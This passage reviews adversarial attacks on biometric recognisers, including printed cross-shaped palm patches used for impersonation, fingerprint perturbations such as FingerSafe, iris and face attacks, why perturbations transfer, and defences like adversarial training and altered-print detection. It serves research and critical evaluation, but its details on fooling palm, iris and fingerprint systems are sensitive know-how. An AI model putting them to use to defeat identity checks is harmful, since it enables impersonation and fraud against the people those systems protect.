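
On CCNet, the cross-shaped patch loses most of its effect and no longer outperforms the square one. On ResNet-18, both patches work better when they are trained on the other dataset, perhaps because Tongji has 12,000 images to learn from and IITD only 2,300. Success on a new network doesn't guarantee success on new people and cameras.

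Liu and colleagues tested only neural networks. I expect a small patch to have much less effect on the original Competitive Code, because each point counts separately. The cross covers about 4% of the palm square. If the filters reach ten pixels beyond its edge, the cross affects about a sixth of the codes, and the rest match as before.

### Shape, placement or plain covering?

The cross consists of two bars of about 40 by 10 pixels and covers roughly 700 pixels, while the square covers 729. The chance that a random straight line hits a shape in one piece is proportional to the length of a string pulled tight around it, which is about 125 pixels for the cross and 108 for the square. A random line across the palm is therefore only about 16% more likely to hit the cross. For an equilateral triangle with the same area as the cross, the string would be 121 pixels long, and Liu and colleagues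 found that a triangular patch was also competitive. This order fits the idea that a good patch hits more lines, but 16% seems too little to explain the gap between 79.25% for the cross and 7.95% for the square on CCNet. The arms of the cross are also long straight bars, which direction filters might detect as extra palm lines.

CSPA is a cross without CAAP's modules, so it helps separate the effect of shape from that of the rest of the method. On CompNet and CO3Net, CSPA transfers almost as well as the full CAAP cross and far better than the CAAP square, so shape seems to matter most there. The reverse is true on MobileNetV2, where the CAAP square reaches 91.03% and CSPA only 43.75%. Transfer to CCNet seems to require both the cross shape and the modules. The comparison is rough because CSPA also differs from CAAP in other ways.

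Liu and colleagues' ablation, which switched the modules on and off, suggests that placement matters most. Without any of the three modules, the patch defeated CompNet in 35.79% of cases. The placement module alone raised this to 89.52%, while MS-DIFE or the capture simulator alone left it at about 36%. On CCNet, placement raised the rate from 63.79% to 97.43%. Adding either of the other modules to placement lowered the rate on CompNet to about 84%, but adding both raised it to 99.80%. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell how much of this variation is due to chance.

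These patches were computed on the networks they attacked, so the ablation doesn't show which module helps transfer. Part of the gain may also come from size, because the placement module can enlarge the patch and larger crosses worked better in a separate test. Reporting the patch's average area after placement would show whether it does.

Any object in the middle of the palm hides some lines, but Liu and colleagues don't report a control test showing how often a plain grey cross causes an error. The PGD patch almost never fooled CCNet in the hold-out test, so covering a small area is not enough by itself to fool that network. But the patch fooled VGG-16 in 87.05% of cases, and a plain sticker might have done nearly as well there.

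### Impersonation and the printed patch

Liu and colleagues also computed patches that make a network identify a palm as one chosen person's. On IITD, these succeeded in 99.65% of cases on CompNet and 86.38% on CCNet, but in only 1.83% on VGG-16. They targeted the same person throughout, so other people may be easier or harder to imitate.

Oddly, both of the high targeted figures exceed the success rates of the untargeted patches, which only had to cause some error (92.98% and 79.48%). Wrongly identifying a palm as the chosen person's is itself an error, so the targeted patches caused errors more often than the patches designed only to do that. The untargeted figures for these two networks therefore understate how often such a patch can cause an error.

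Liu and colleagues photographed ten people wearing printed patches, taking 20 pictures of each person for the untargeted attack and 20 for the targeted one. They counted an attack on a person as successful if at least one of the 20 pictures produced the wrong name or, in the targeted test, the chosen name. By this measure, they report high success for untargeted patches and lower success for targeted ones.

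The measure is very lenient. If each picture had an independent 10% chance of fooling the network, the chance of at least one success in 20 would be

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88,$$

so about 88% of people would count as defeated by a patch that fails nine times out of ten. Pictures of the same hand are not really independent, which would lower the figure. Even without a patch, a network that misread 1% of pictures would "lose" about 18% of people this way. The share of successful pictures, next to the same share for bare hands, would be much more informative.

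The measure does suit an attacker who can try 20 times unnoticed. Somebody at a shop terminal probably can't.

The physical test is especially important because, in the digital tests, the placement module adjusts the patch to every new image, including its size and brightness. A printed patch has a fixed size and ink, and its position depends on how accurately the wearer applies it. Since placement accounts for most of the gain in the ablation, the digital rates may be well above what the same patch achieves on skin. Repeating the digital test with one fixed position and size would show how large the difference is.

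Liu and colleagues did not include a check for fake hands either. *GBU-Palm* (2026) provides 21,326 videos of 210 palms for developing such checks. A patch on a living hand is a difficult case for these checks because most of what the camera records is genuine. Training the recognisers on CAAP patches reduced the attack's success but did not stop it.

### Earlier palm attacks, irises and veins

*An Enhanced Palmprint Adversarial Attack Against Visible and Invisible Features* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the nearest earlier palm attack, which worked only on image files. It extracted the main lines of the palm and aimed the perturbation at them and at less visible features that a network picked out, so it targeted the palm's structure more directly than CAAP does. Yang, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling visual and identity features for adversarial palm-vein image attack*,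 trained a network to redraw palm-vein images so that they look almost the same but no longer identify their owner.

Iris recognition is a closer comparison, because many iris recognisers also turn Gabor responses into a code. In *Adversarial Examples to Fool Iris Recognition Systems*, Soleymani, Dabouei and colleagues (2019) could not compute gradients through the conventional coding software, so they trained a neural network to imitate it and attacked that network.

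Ogino, Kakizaki and colleagues (2024), in *Outsmarting Biometric Imposters*, avoided the imitation by rebuilding the Gabor filters of OSIRIS, an open-source iris recogniser, as layers of a network. They then altered one person's iris image until its filter responses resembled those of a chosen victim. With a budget of 8/255, the altered images fooled OSIRIS in 86.5% of 200 attempts, compared with 67% for their version of the imitation method. The attack also transferred to USITv3, another handcrafted recogniser, in 82% of attempts, but to T-Center, a neural network, in only 2.5%.

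When printed on paper and shown to a camera, the same noise fooled OSIRIS in 64% of attempts and USITv3 in 38%. Unlike the CAAP figures, these count individual attempts. Blending the two people's irises did even better on the image files, with 94% on OSIRIS, although that method has no pixel budget.

*Analysis of Master Vein Attacks on Finger Vein Recognition Systems* (2022) describes artificial images designed to match as many people as possible. Against Miura's handcrafted recogniser, the best of the vein-like images reached a false accept rate of 88.79%. Images that did not look like veins reached 94.21%, so images did not need realistic vein structure to fool that system.

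## Why would structural changes transfer better than pixel noise?

FingerSafe's noise worked on recognisers that weren't used to compute it, and the cross-shaped palm patch often did too. Li and colleagues argue that FingerSafe's noise transfers because every fingerprint recogniser, whatever its design, has to tell fingers apart by their ridges. Noise that changes the ridges should therefore mislead all of them.

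This explanation is plausible, but experiments so far have tested it only indirectly. Its assumptions are also only partly true of real recognisers, and face researchers have achieved excellent transfer with pixel noise optimised without a term for facial structure.

### One structure, many recognisers

Suppose that recogniser number i works in two stages:

$$f_i(x)=h_i\big(S(x)\big).$$

Each recogniser first applies S, which extracts the ridge structure from the image x, and then h_i, which turns that structure into a decision. S is the same for every recogniser, but h_i differs between them. If noise δ doesn't change the structure, S(x + δ) equals S(x), so no recogniser changes its answer. If δ changes the structure, every h_i receives a different input, although it may still give the same answer.

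The formula is informative only if S discards much of the image. If S(x) is the whole image, the formula fits any group of recognisers, and all noise counts as structural.

Taken literally, the formula also leaves FingerSafe little to improve. If the surrogate reads nothing but S, plain PGD can fool it only by changing S, and that change reaches every other recogniser as well. The advantage of structural noise therefore comes most naturally from a surrogate that reads something the targets ignore:

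$$f_i(x)=h_i\big(S(x),\,T_i(x)\big),$$

where T_i is whatever else recogniser i uses, such as the fine texture of the skin.

In an invented example, a protector has one unit of noise to divide between ridges and texture. Putting it all into ridges increases the feature distance by 1 on both the surrogate and the target. Putting it all into texture increases the distance by 3 on the surrogate and 0 on the target. PGD on the surrogate therefore puts all the noise into texture, which has no effect on the target. If an orientation loss adds 4 to the objective for ridge changes, ridges score 5 and texture scores 3, so PGD puts all the noise into ridges. The distance on the surrogate then grows by 1 instead of 3, but the distance on the target also grows by 1.

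FingerSafe's results don't show that disadvantage on the surrogate. But both PGD and FingerSafe brought the surrogate's true accept rate close to zero, so any difference between them would be hard to see.

### Texture, tolerance and the wrong S

Some fingerprint networks probably use texture. DeepPrint's sensitivity to pixel noise suggests this, though the noise was computed on DeepPrint itself. Against such networks, texture noise may transfer as well as structural noise.

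Recognisers may also extract different structures. The iris attack on OSIRIS usually transferred to another handcrafted recogniser but hardly ever to a neural network. The formula predicts this if the handcrafted systems share an S that the network doesn't use.

FingerSafe's loss doesn't contain S itself either, only one estimate of ridge direction computed from averaged gradients. Noise can change that estimate without changing the ridges much, especially where they are faint. Li and colleagues write that a distorted orientation field will force a change in the underlying ridge features. This holds for software that estimates direction in a similar way, but a different estimator might still find the true ridges.

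The last difficulty is that each h_i ignores small changes in S, because designers build matchers to accept wet, twisted and badly pressed fingers. The commercial minutiae matchers, for example, lost little accuracy when minutiae moved by 10 pixels, so a structural change below that limit fails on all of them.

### What a filter lets through

Li and colleagues also make the narrower argument that enhancement filters keep the ridge-like patterns in ordinary adversarial noise and remove the rest, so noise that consists mostly of ridge-like patterns survives.

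A Gabor template g shows how large the difference can be. For a fixed template, filtering is linear:

$$g*(x+\delta)=g*x+g*\delta .$$

The noise therefore matters only to the extent that g ∗ δ is large. Cappelli's template for ridges nine pixels apart, when scaled so that correctly aligned ridges keep their full strength, reduces random noise of +8 or −8 at each pixel to a typical size of about 0.85 grey levels. Sinusoidal stripes with an amplitude of 8 and the same direction and spacing as the ridges keep their full amplitude.

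But those stripes can only strengthen, weaken or shift the ridges, not turn them. On ridges with an amplitude of 12, the stripes could shift them sideways by about 0.8 pixels, which any matcher would tolerate. Stripes at 45 degrees to the ridges do turn the estimated direction, but a correctly aligned template reduces them to about 1 grey level, hardly more than the random noise.

Orientation noise can get through the filter by changing which template the software picks. If the estimated direction turns by 12 degrees, the template turns with it and lets through more than twice as much of the 45-degree stripes. Turning the estimate and getting through the filter therefore reinforce each other. Filters that don't depend on an estimated direction may behave differently. Frangi, for instance, let much of the ordinary noise through.

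The filtering argument also suggests that a protector could make such noise more simply, by putting the filter in front of the surrogate and running plain PGD through both. By the chain rule, the gradient then passes back through the filter. For a fixed, symmetric Gabor template, this amounts to filtering the gradient with the same template, so the noise would be ridge-like without any orientation loss. Li and colleagues computed all the noise in their filter tests on a surrogate without a filter, so their results don't show whether FingerSafe would beat this method.

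### Non-robust features

Pixel noise often transfers too, and the best-known explanation comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature φ is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

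$$\mathbb E\big[y\,\varphi(x)\big]\ge\rho>0 .$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst perturbation in the allowed set Δ:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}y\,\varphi(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0 .$$

Suppose a feature's average agreement with the label is 0.4, but noise within the budget can lower it by 0.6, to −0.2. The feature is useful but non-robust, because after the attack it points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, robust or not. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar non-robust features, and noise that flips those features then fools both.

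Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They added faint noise that made a standard network misclassify each picture, then relabelled the picture with the class the network predicted, so every label looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified 43.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. The noise must therefore contain patterns that are useful for classifying real images.

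Ilyas and colleagues also made such pictures with a ResNet-50 and trained five other architectures on them. The better an architecture learned from the pictures, the more often ResNet-50's adversarial images fooled ordinary networks of that architecture. They don't claim that all adversarial noise works like this, and they cite Nakkiran's example of noise that doesn't transfer and from which a new network learns nothing useful.

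If they are right, structural and pixel noise differ less than they seem to, because pixel noise can also transfer through shared features that people can't see. Ridge direction can also be non-robust in their sense. The same noise changes the direction of faint ridges much more than that of strong ones, so this feature may be robust in a clear scan and non-robust in a dim photograph. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues further that non-robust features rely on the same patterns as robust ones. If so, noise that looks meaningless might still disturb the ridges.

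### Surrogates that ignore fragile detail

Adversarial training trains a network on perturbed images so that it relies less on fragile features. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 image classifiers this way and used some of them as surrogates. The table shows how many images the target networks still classified correctly, so a lower figure means better transfer.

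| Surrogate | Ordinary target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Noise from adversarially trained surrogates transferred better to both kinds of target. Awad and colleagues also mapped which pixels influenced the networks and found that the adversarially trained ones tended to respond to more meaningful parts of the image. This fits the idea that noise transfers better when it targets robust features that models share. However, the gain on ordinary targets was only about six percentage points, and the perturbation budget was 16/255, twice FingerSafe's.

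PGD noise computed on an adversarially trained fingerprint network might therefore disturb the ridges even without a loss term for orientation. If that noise transferred as well as FingerSafe's perturbations, an explicit formula for ridge direction would be convenient but not necessary for transfer.

### How similar do two models have to be?

Two recognisers can share a weakness even if they represent images differently. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove this for an extreme case. One network computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the image. The other uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so the networks give the same output for every image, and any noise that fools one also fools the other.

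Changes made directly to the internal representation usually don't transfer. If Q is a random rotation and the representation has 768 numbers, the change that most harms one network moves the other only about 3% as much on average, and in the harmless direction as often as the harmful one. Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast in ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Good transfer to a fingerprint network therefore doesn't prove that the network computes an orientation field, since it may just respond to images in a similar way.

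Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, measured which similarities between detectors help attacks transfer. They trained 60 detectors of AI-made or AI-altered faces, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. Using a perturbation budget of 8/255, they compared pairs of detectors that shared one of these properties with otherwise matched pairs that didn't. The table shows how many percentage points sharing each property added to the attack success rate.

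| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |

AutoAttack combines several standard attacks, while CW-EOT searches for noise that still works after small random shifts, rotations and changes of size. CW-EOT transferred better than AutoAttack overall, and its transfer depended more on whether networks shared training data than on whether they shared a design. The networks in the FingerSafe tests had different designs but were trained on the same collection of finger photographs, so some of the transfer between them may come from the shared data.

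Mamede and colleagues also show that testing a single surrogate can be misleading. Averaged over all the surrogates, AutoAttack succeeded in 7% of cases and CW-EOT in 20%. Yet for 64% of images, at least one surrogate produced noise that worked, even after excluding surrogates that shared the target's design or were trained on all its training data. An attacker couldn't know in advance which surrogate to use, so 64% is an upper bound. Still, poor transfer from one surrogate doesn't show that a target is safe from pixel noise, and the methods compared with FingerSafe mostly used only one surrogate in the filter tests.

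### What FingerSafe's ablations show

The most direct evidence comes from tests in which Li and colleagues left out parts of FingerSafe's loss. The table shows how often three recognisers identified the right person, and people's ratings of how natural the pictures looked, from 1 to 7.

| Loss terms | ResNet50 | ResNet50 behind MHS | ScatNet behind MHS | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 94.12% | 93.38% | 83.82% | 5.56 |
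| Feature distance and contrast | 0.74% | 25.00% | 54.41% | 5.35 |
| Feature distance and orientation | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.21% | 2.73 |
| All three | 0.00% | 0.74% | 3.68% | 4.75 |

The percentages fit a test set of 136 photographs. With the MHS filter, the thief identified 34 of them without the orientation loss and one with it, a difference far too large to be chance. On ResNet50 without the filter, which was also the surrogate, the corresponding counts were one and zero. The orientation loss therefore matters most when a filter extracts the ridges first, as expected from the filtering argument.

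Transfer between bare networks depends less on the orientation loss. The best method without one came within three percentage points of FingerSafe in verification, and within about five in identification, when the target was ResNet50 or DenseNet121 and the surrogate was a different network. The orientation loss may still make the choice of surrogate less important. Against InceptionV3, noise from Malhotra and colleagues' method left a true accept rate of 50.50% when it was generated on ResNet50 and 19.03% when it was generated on DenseNet121. For FingerSafe, the rates were 3.86% and 4.73%.

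Only part of FingerSafe's advantage behind the filter comes from the orientation loss. With plain PGD, the thief identified 67 of the 136 photographs, and half the improvement, from 67 to 34, appeared before Li and colleagues added that loss. FingerSafe's feature distance may be a better target than the loss PGD used, or the contrast penalty may push the noise towards coarser patterns that the filter keeps.

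The orientation loss also made the images look less natural. All the versions obey the same per-pixel limit, but the orientation noise may be larger on average, in which case some of its success would come from its size rather than its direction. Comparing the average size of the noise across versions would settle this.

Li and colleagues also varied λ, the weight of the orientation loss. With a filter in front of the target, the true accept rate fell from 71.27% at λ = 1 to 4.85% at λ = 100, then rose slightly at λ = 1,000. A steady trend as the weight increases is better evidence than a single comparison. But FingerSafe's update depends only on the ratios between the weights, so raising λ also weakens the contrast penalty and the feature distance relative to the orientation loss.

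A separate test of γ, the weight of the contrast penalty, helps distinguish these effects. Both tests gave 4.85% at the standard setting, so they presumably used the same recogniser.

| Feature distance : orientation : contrast | True accept rate |
|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 500 | 71.27% |
| 1 : 100 : 50,000 | 41.26% |
| 1 : 100 : 500 | 4.85% |

The first two rows have the same ratio of orientation weight to contrast weight, so a weaker contrast penalty can't explain why protection is 30 points better in the second. They differ only in the feature distance, which has a hundredth of the relative weight in the second row. Between the second and third rows, the rate falls by another 36 points, but some of that may come from allowing more visible noise. The comparison of the first two rows is therefore the paper's best sign that targeting ridge direction helps in itself.

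Two controls are missing. Every version kept the feature distance, so none isolates the effect of the orientation loss. Li and colleagues also didn't test ridge-like noise with random directions, so it is hard to tell the effect of turning the ridges from the effect of adding ridge-like patterns.

### A structural change that transferred badly

Deb and colleagues also built a version of AdvBiom for faces and compared it with a method that warps a face by moving landmarks such as the corners of the eyes. The table shows how often each attack made a recogniser reject the right person, at a false accept rate of 0.1%. FaceNet was the surrogate. The last column gives similarity to the original picture, where 1 means identical.

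| Attack | FaceNet | ArcFace | Commercial A | Commercial B | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warping | 23.34% | 3.43% | 8.89% | 5.05% | 0.82 |
| PGD | 99.70% | 33.25% | 18.74% | 1.49% | 0.29 |
| FGSM | 99.96% | 35.30% | 32.48% | 18.75% | 0.25 |
| AdvBiom | 99.67% | 64.53% | 82.98% | 60.71% | 0.95 |

On ArcFace, warping did about a tenth as well as PGD. Geometry is part of a face's structure, so this result counts against a general rule that structural changes transfer better. Deb and colleagues attribute the result to modern face recognisers being robust to such deformation. That seems right, since the recognisers are trained on photographs of people smiling, talking and turning their heads.

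But warping was weak on FaceNet too, so the low figures don't mainly show a loss in transfer. Warping kept 15% of its FaceNet success rate on ArcFace and 22% on the second commercial product, while PGD kept 33% and 1.5%. By that measure, neither method clearly transfers better. The measure is rough because PGD's success rate on FaceNet was already close to 100% and had little room to go higher.

AdvBiom transferred best. Its face version trains a network to add noise to a face image so that FaceNet no longer matches it to the original. This is a pixel-level attack whose loss has no term for facial structure, but the network still learned to put most of the noise on important structures, namely the eyebrows, eyes and nose.

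Deb and colleagues think their perturbation transfers because different recognisers rely on the same regions of the face. As evidence, they show that FaceNet and ArcFace produce similar patterns of correlation between 1,456 images of ten people. This is weak support, because any two accurate recognisers will rate photographs of the same person as similar and photographs of different people as dissimilar, even if one relies on the eyes and the other on the chin. Adding the same amount of noise to the cheeks and forehead would be a better test.

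AdvBiom's training could also explain much of the result. Its network was trained on nearly half a million photographs, so it had to produce noise that works on faces in general, whereas PGD fits its noise to one image and one model. PGD's repeated fitting seems to have hurt transfer. Against the second commercial product, it succeeded in only 1.49% of comparisons, while FGSM, which takes a single step, succeeded in 18.75%.

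### Better surrogates without any structure

*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2025) made pixel noise transfer better by changing only the surrogate models. The method trains MobileFace, a small network, twice, once from its existing weights and once from random ones. It saves copies during training and attacks them all together. It also adjusts the copies' internal features to work against the attack, so the noise has to succeed on harder models.

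The attack attempted impersonation, the harder task, with a budget of 10 grey levels. The table shows its success rate on three recognisers that were not used to compute the noise.

| Method | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFace alone | 5.3% | 73.4% | 7.5% |
| With varied copies | 35.9% | 91.3% | 67.9% |
| With varied copies and harder features | 67.7% | 98.2% | 90.8% |

On FaceNet, that is a twelvefold improvement without any model of the face. Weak surrogate models may therefore explain some of the poor transfer of pixel noise in the fingerprint studies.

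However, variety helps only if it covers the relevant difference. LowKey computed its fingerprint noise on three networks at once, but none of them included a filter. When the HG filter was applied before recognition, the true accept rate for photographs protected by LowKey was still 80.72%, compared with 88.06% for clean ones. A fair comparison with FingerSafe would combine Zhou and colleagues' approach with several enhancement filters.

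Marrone and Sansone (2021), in *On the transferability of adversarial perturbation attacks against fingerprint based authentication systems*, studied pixel-level transfer on fingerprints, but between models that detect fake fingers rather than models that identify people. They computed noise on a substitute detector, submitted the altered print to a very different one and examined the effect on the whole login system. A good fake copies the owner's ridges, so a detector presumably has to rely on other signs, such as texture. Transfer between two such detectors would show that they share features outside S, but it would be little evidence about models that identify people.

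### Or does the change destroy the identity?

A change can also defeat every recogniser by removing the information that identifies the person. Every recogniser fails on a completely covered palm, for example, but not because they share a weakness.

Small noise can also remove the identity from faint ridges. If their amplitude is below 8 grey levels, changing each pixel by up to 8 levels is enough to flatten them to grey. More generally, if photographs of two fingers differ by no more than 16 levels at any pixel, the image halfway between them is within 8 levels of both, and no recogniser could identify which finger it came from. Strong ridges are safe from this, because two different prints with an amplitude of 60 differ by up to 120 levels. Moving minutiae by two ridge widths, as AdvBiom does to fingerprints, has no per-pixel limit and is more likely to remove the identity.

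In another FingerSafe experiment, Li and colleagues trained recognisers only on protected photographs and tested them on clean ones. ResNet50 still identified 75.74% of people, compared with 94.12% after training on clean photographs, and InceptionV3 identified 83.82%, compared with 91.18%. The protected photographs therefore still contained a lot of information useful for recognising fingers, but they may not have contained the right identity. If the test compared clean photographs with each other, a network could do well by learning how to compare ridge patterns in general.

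If a structural change works only because current recognisers share a weakness, a better recogniser can overcome it. The owner of a photograph wants the change to remove the identity from the image, because then no filter or new recogniser can recover it.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

An easy control could test whether changing the direction of the ridges matters. It would add stripes with the same spacing as the ridges but a random direction in each patch, and compare their protection with that of noise computed from the orientation loss alone. Both should be equally strong after filtering. If the random stripes protect as well, getting through the filter is enough, and turning the ridges adds no protection.

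Another test would be to run PGD through a filter in front of the surrogate, then attack recognisers behind other filters. If the filtering argument is right, most of FingerSafe's advantage should disappear.

Researchers could also compute noise that changes a network's features as much as possible while a penalty keeps ridge directions and minutiae fixed. Recognisers that still fail must use something other than ridge directions and minutiae. This test would measure how much each recogniser depends on texture, without comparing matchers to which the attacker had unequal access.

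A larger study could use Mamede and colleagues' design. Three network designs, each with and without a filter and trained separately on two sets of photographs, give 12 recognisers and 132 ordered pairs of surrogate and target. If shared ridge structure explains FingerSafe's success, FingerSafe's lead over pixel noise should be largest when only the target has a filter and small when both do. A large lead among networks without filters that were trained on different photographs would suggest that they also depend on ridge direction.

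Researchers could test whether protected photographs still contain identifying information by training a new recogniser to match them with clean prints of the same fingers, then trying it on people it has never seen. Success would show that the information survived, but failure may mean either that it is gone or that the recogniser is not good enough. Repeating the test at different ridge strengths would help, because noise of 8 grey levels can erase faint ridges but not strong ones.

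## Which defences resist, detect or undo a structural change?

A recogniser can be designed to tolerate altered images, reject images that look altered, or repair them before matching. Some of these methods work well against cut and burnt fingers, and others against faint pixel noise, but few have been tested on changes aimed at ridges or palm lines. The same methods also help someone trying to steal biometric data from a photograph that its owner has perturbed for protection.

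### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training makes the attack part of the training. For each image x with correct answer y, the software looks for the perturbation δ that does the most damage to the current network. It then adjusts the network's weights w so that the network gets the damaged image right:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L\big(f_w(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

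L is the training loss and Δ is the set of perturbations the designer chooses to train against. For PGD noise, Δ contains every change within the budget ε, and for CAAP it would contain patches. The network is trained only on perturbations in Δ, so training on faint noise doesn't ensure that it will resist bent ridges. Δ can also be too wide, because if the allowed changes can turn two people's prints into the same image, no network can identify both correctly.

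Liu and colleagues retrained the three networks designed for palms (CCNet, CompNet and CO3Net) on images with CAAP patches, then computed new patches against the retrained networks. This is a much better test than reusing the old patches, which might fail only because the networks had learned to ignore those particular patterns. The attack's success rate fell by different amounts on the three networks but remained substantial on all of them. Liu and colleagues show the rates only in a chart. They also don't report the retrained networks' accuracy on clean palms, so we can't tell whether the defence reduces it.

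Unlike faint noise, a patch covers only a small area, which is a weakness that a defence can exploit. Suppose a recogniser divides the palm image of 128 by 128 pixels into 16 squares, reads each one separately and takes a vote. An upright cross with arms of 40 by 10 pixels can touch at most six squares, wherever it lies, so at least ten remain clean. However, a single square may not contain enough lines to identify anyone, and Liu and colleagues didn't test a design like this.

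### A fingerprint defence with conflicting results

Manzoor (2025), in *Architecting Secure and Adaptive Intelligent Systems for Multidisciplinary Biometric and Mobility Challenges*, a doctoral thesis, describes a defence made for fingerprints. It is called ARFD. A neural network extracts features from the print at three image sizes, since noise that disrupts one size may leave the others usable. The software then measures how far the features f lie from those of normal prints:

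$$\delta=\frac{\lVert f-\mu\rVert_2}{\sigma},$$

where μ is the average for clean training prints and σ their spread. If δ exceeds 2.5, ARFD gives the unusual features less weight.

Manzoor tested ARFD against FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The tests used SOCOFing, a public collection of 6,000 prints from 600 people. The thesis gives two sets of accuracy figures for these attacks.

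| Attack | No defence | ARFD, component tests | ARFD, main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not given | Not given | 87.77% |
| FGSM | 72.8% | 91.8% | 84.50% |
| PGD | 69.4% | 89.2% | 82.34% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 65.7% | 88.5% | 81.12% |

In the component tests, ARFD is more accurate under every attack than on clean prints in the main results. The error rates are also inconsistent. Manzoor reports a false accept rate of 4.8%, a false reject rate of 8.5% and an equal error rate of 2.8%. Moving the threshold lowers one of the first two rates only by raising the other, so the equal error rate, where they meet, must lie between 4.8% and 8.5%.

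It is also unclear what the accuracy measures. The people in the test set don't appear in the training set, so a classifier with a fixed list of people couldn't identify them. The sample images are labelled "real" and "altered", so the network may have been learning to distinguish real images from altered ones instead of recognising people.

I wouldn't put much weight on these results, even for pixel noise, because, as Manzoor acknowledges, attacks designed around the defence remain untested. ARFD also takes about 3.5 times as long per print as the undefended network. Structural changes are likely to be harder for it, because the value δ measures how unusual a print is compared with clean prints in general, and a print with cleanly redrawn ridges may resemble a normal print from somebody else.

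Another approach is to change how the recogniser represents minutiae. *Topology Aware Fingerprint Representation* describes a network that treats minutiae as linked points in a graph instead of separate points, to cope better with noise, distortion and partial prints. This should help against a smooth bend, which keeps neighbouring minutiae together. It should help less when an attacker moves each minutia separately, because moving two neighbours 20 pixels each can change the distance between them by as much as 40 pixels.

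### How cut and burnt fingers give themselves away

People altered their fingerprints with knives, acid and surgery long before anyone used software. Yoon and colleagues studied 1,335 pairs of fingerprints taken before and after physical alteration, and VeriFinger failed to match 83% of the pairs. The researchers sort the alterations into three types. Obliteration destroys the ridges by cutting, burning or scraping. Distortion moves skin so that the ridges are intact but run in unnatural directions. Imitation leaves a pattern that still looks like a normal fingerprint, for example after a skilled graft.

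Their detector looks for sudden changes in ridge direction, which natural prints have only at their singular points. It describes the whole orientation field with two polynomials in the position (x, y), one for the cosine of the doubled angle and one for the sine:

$$\cos2\theta\approx\sum_{i=0}^{6}\sum_{j=0}^{i}a_{ij}\,x^{j}y^{i-j},\qquad \sin2\theta\approx\sum_{i=0}^{6}\sum_{j=0}^{i}b_{ij}\,x^{j}y^{i-j}.$$

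Each polynomial has 28 coefficients, so 56 numbers have to describe the ridge direction in 3,600 small blocks. They can follow a smooth flow but not a sudden break. With θ̂ as the direction from the polynomials, the error in each block is

$$e=\frac{\min\big(|\theta-\hat\theta|,\;180^\circ-|\theta-\hat\theta|\big)}{90^\circ}.$$

A block that is 45 degrees off has an error of 0.5. Large errors appear only near the loop centres and junctions in a natural print, but also along scars in an altered one.

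The software also measures the density of minutiae, because scars cut through ridges and create many false endings. It counts the minutiae within 40 pixels of each point to make a density map. A classifier then uses the errors and the densities from nine regions of the print to decide whether it is natural.

Yoon and colleagues compared this method with the simple rule of raising an alarm whenever NFIQ gives its worst grade. The table shows the share of altered cases that each method found.

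| Test | False alarms | Detector | Worst NFIQ grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,433 altered prints | 2.1% | 70.2% | 31.6% |
| People with six or more altered fingers | 0.3% | 66.4% | 26.5% |
| 254 images from a second agency | 2.1% | 33.1% | 9.4% |

The drop in the last row suggests that performance may also fall on other data, although the collection in that row mixed resolutions and compression types. Imitations were hard to detect with both methods. Some false alarms may have been correct, because a few supposedly natural prints looked altered.

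Even a low false alarm rate produces a lot of work at a border. If 100 of a million travellers had altered most of their fingers, the detector would find about 66 of them and also flag about 3,000 innocent people. (The number of altered travellers here is invented.)

### Newer detectors of altered prints

*Altered Fingerprints: Detection and Localization* (Tabassi, Chugh and colleagues, 2018) replaced the hand-designed features with a neural network trained on 4,815 altered prints and as many normal ones, all from law enforcement. The network detected 99.24% of the altered prints with a false alarm rate of 2%. A second network classified small patches around each minutia to locate the alteration, with an equal error rate of 8.5%.

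The 70.2% and 99.24% results can't be compared directly because the two studies used different prints. The altered prints in the 2018 study also came from only 270 people, one of whom contributed 137. Tabassi, Chugh and colleagues kept the training and test images separate, but they don't say that they separated the people. If they didn't, the network could have been trained on a damaged finger and then tested on the same finger from another arrest. The older study's results on a second agency's images show how much performance can fall on new material.

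Much recent work uses the SOCOFing dataset, which includes altered copies of its prints with erased areas, rotated centres and Z-shaped cuts. Obaid and Hathal (2026) review several detectors tested on it, one of which reached 98.55% accuracy. *An Innovative Method for Detecting Double Identity Fingerprints* (Sufyan, Butt and colleagues, 2026) uses it for prints that combine the minutiae of two people. The alterations in SOCOFing are synthetic, so a detector may learn the traces of the software that made them. High accuracy on SOCOFing doesn't show that a detector would find a scar or a change made by different software.

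Abdullah, Hamad and colleagues (2025), in *Innovative Deep Learning Architecture for Enhanced Altered Fingerprint Recognition*, tried to match altered prints with the originals instead of just flagging them. They report accuracies of 96.7%, 98.76% and 99.54% for easy, medium and hard alterations. Oddly, accuracy was highest for the hard alterations. When they lowered the similarity threshold from 0.92 to 0.72, the accuracies dropped to 7.86%, 27.05% and 29.51%. The study used 301 images from four people, which is far too few to say how the method would work in a real database.

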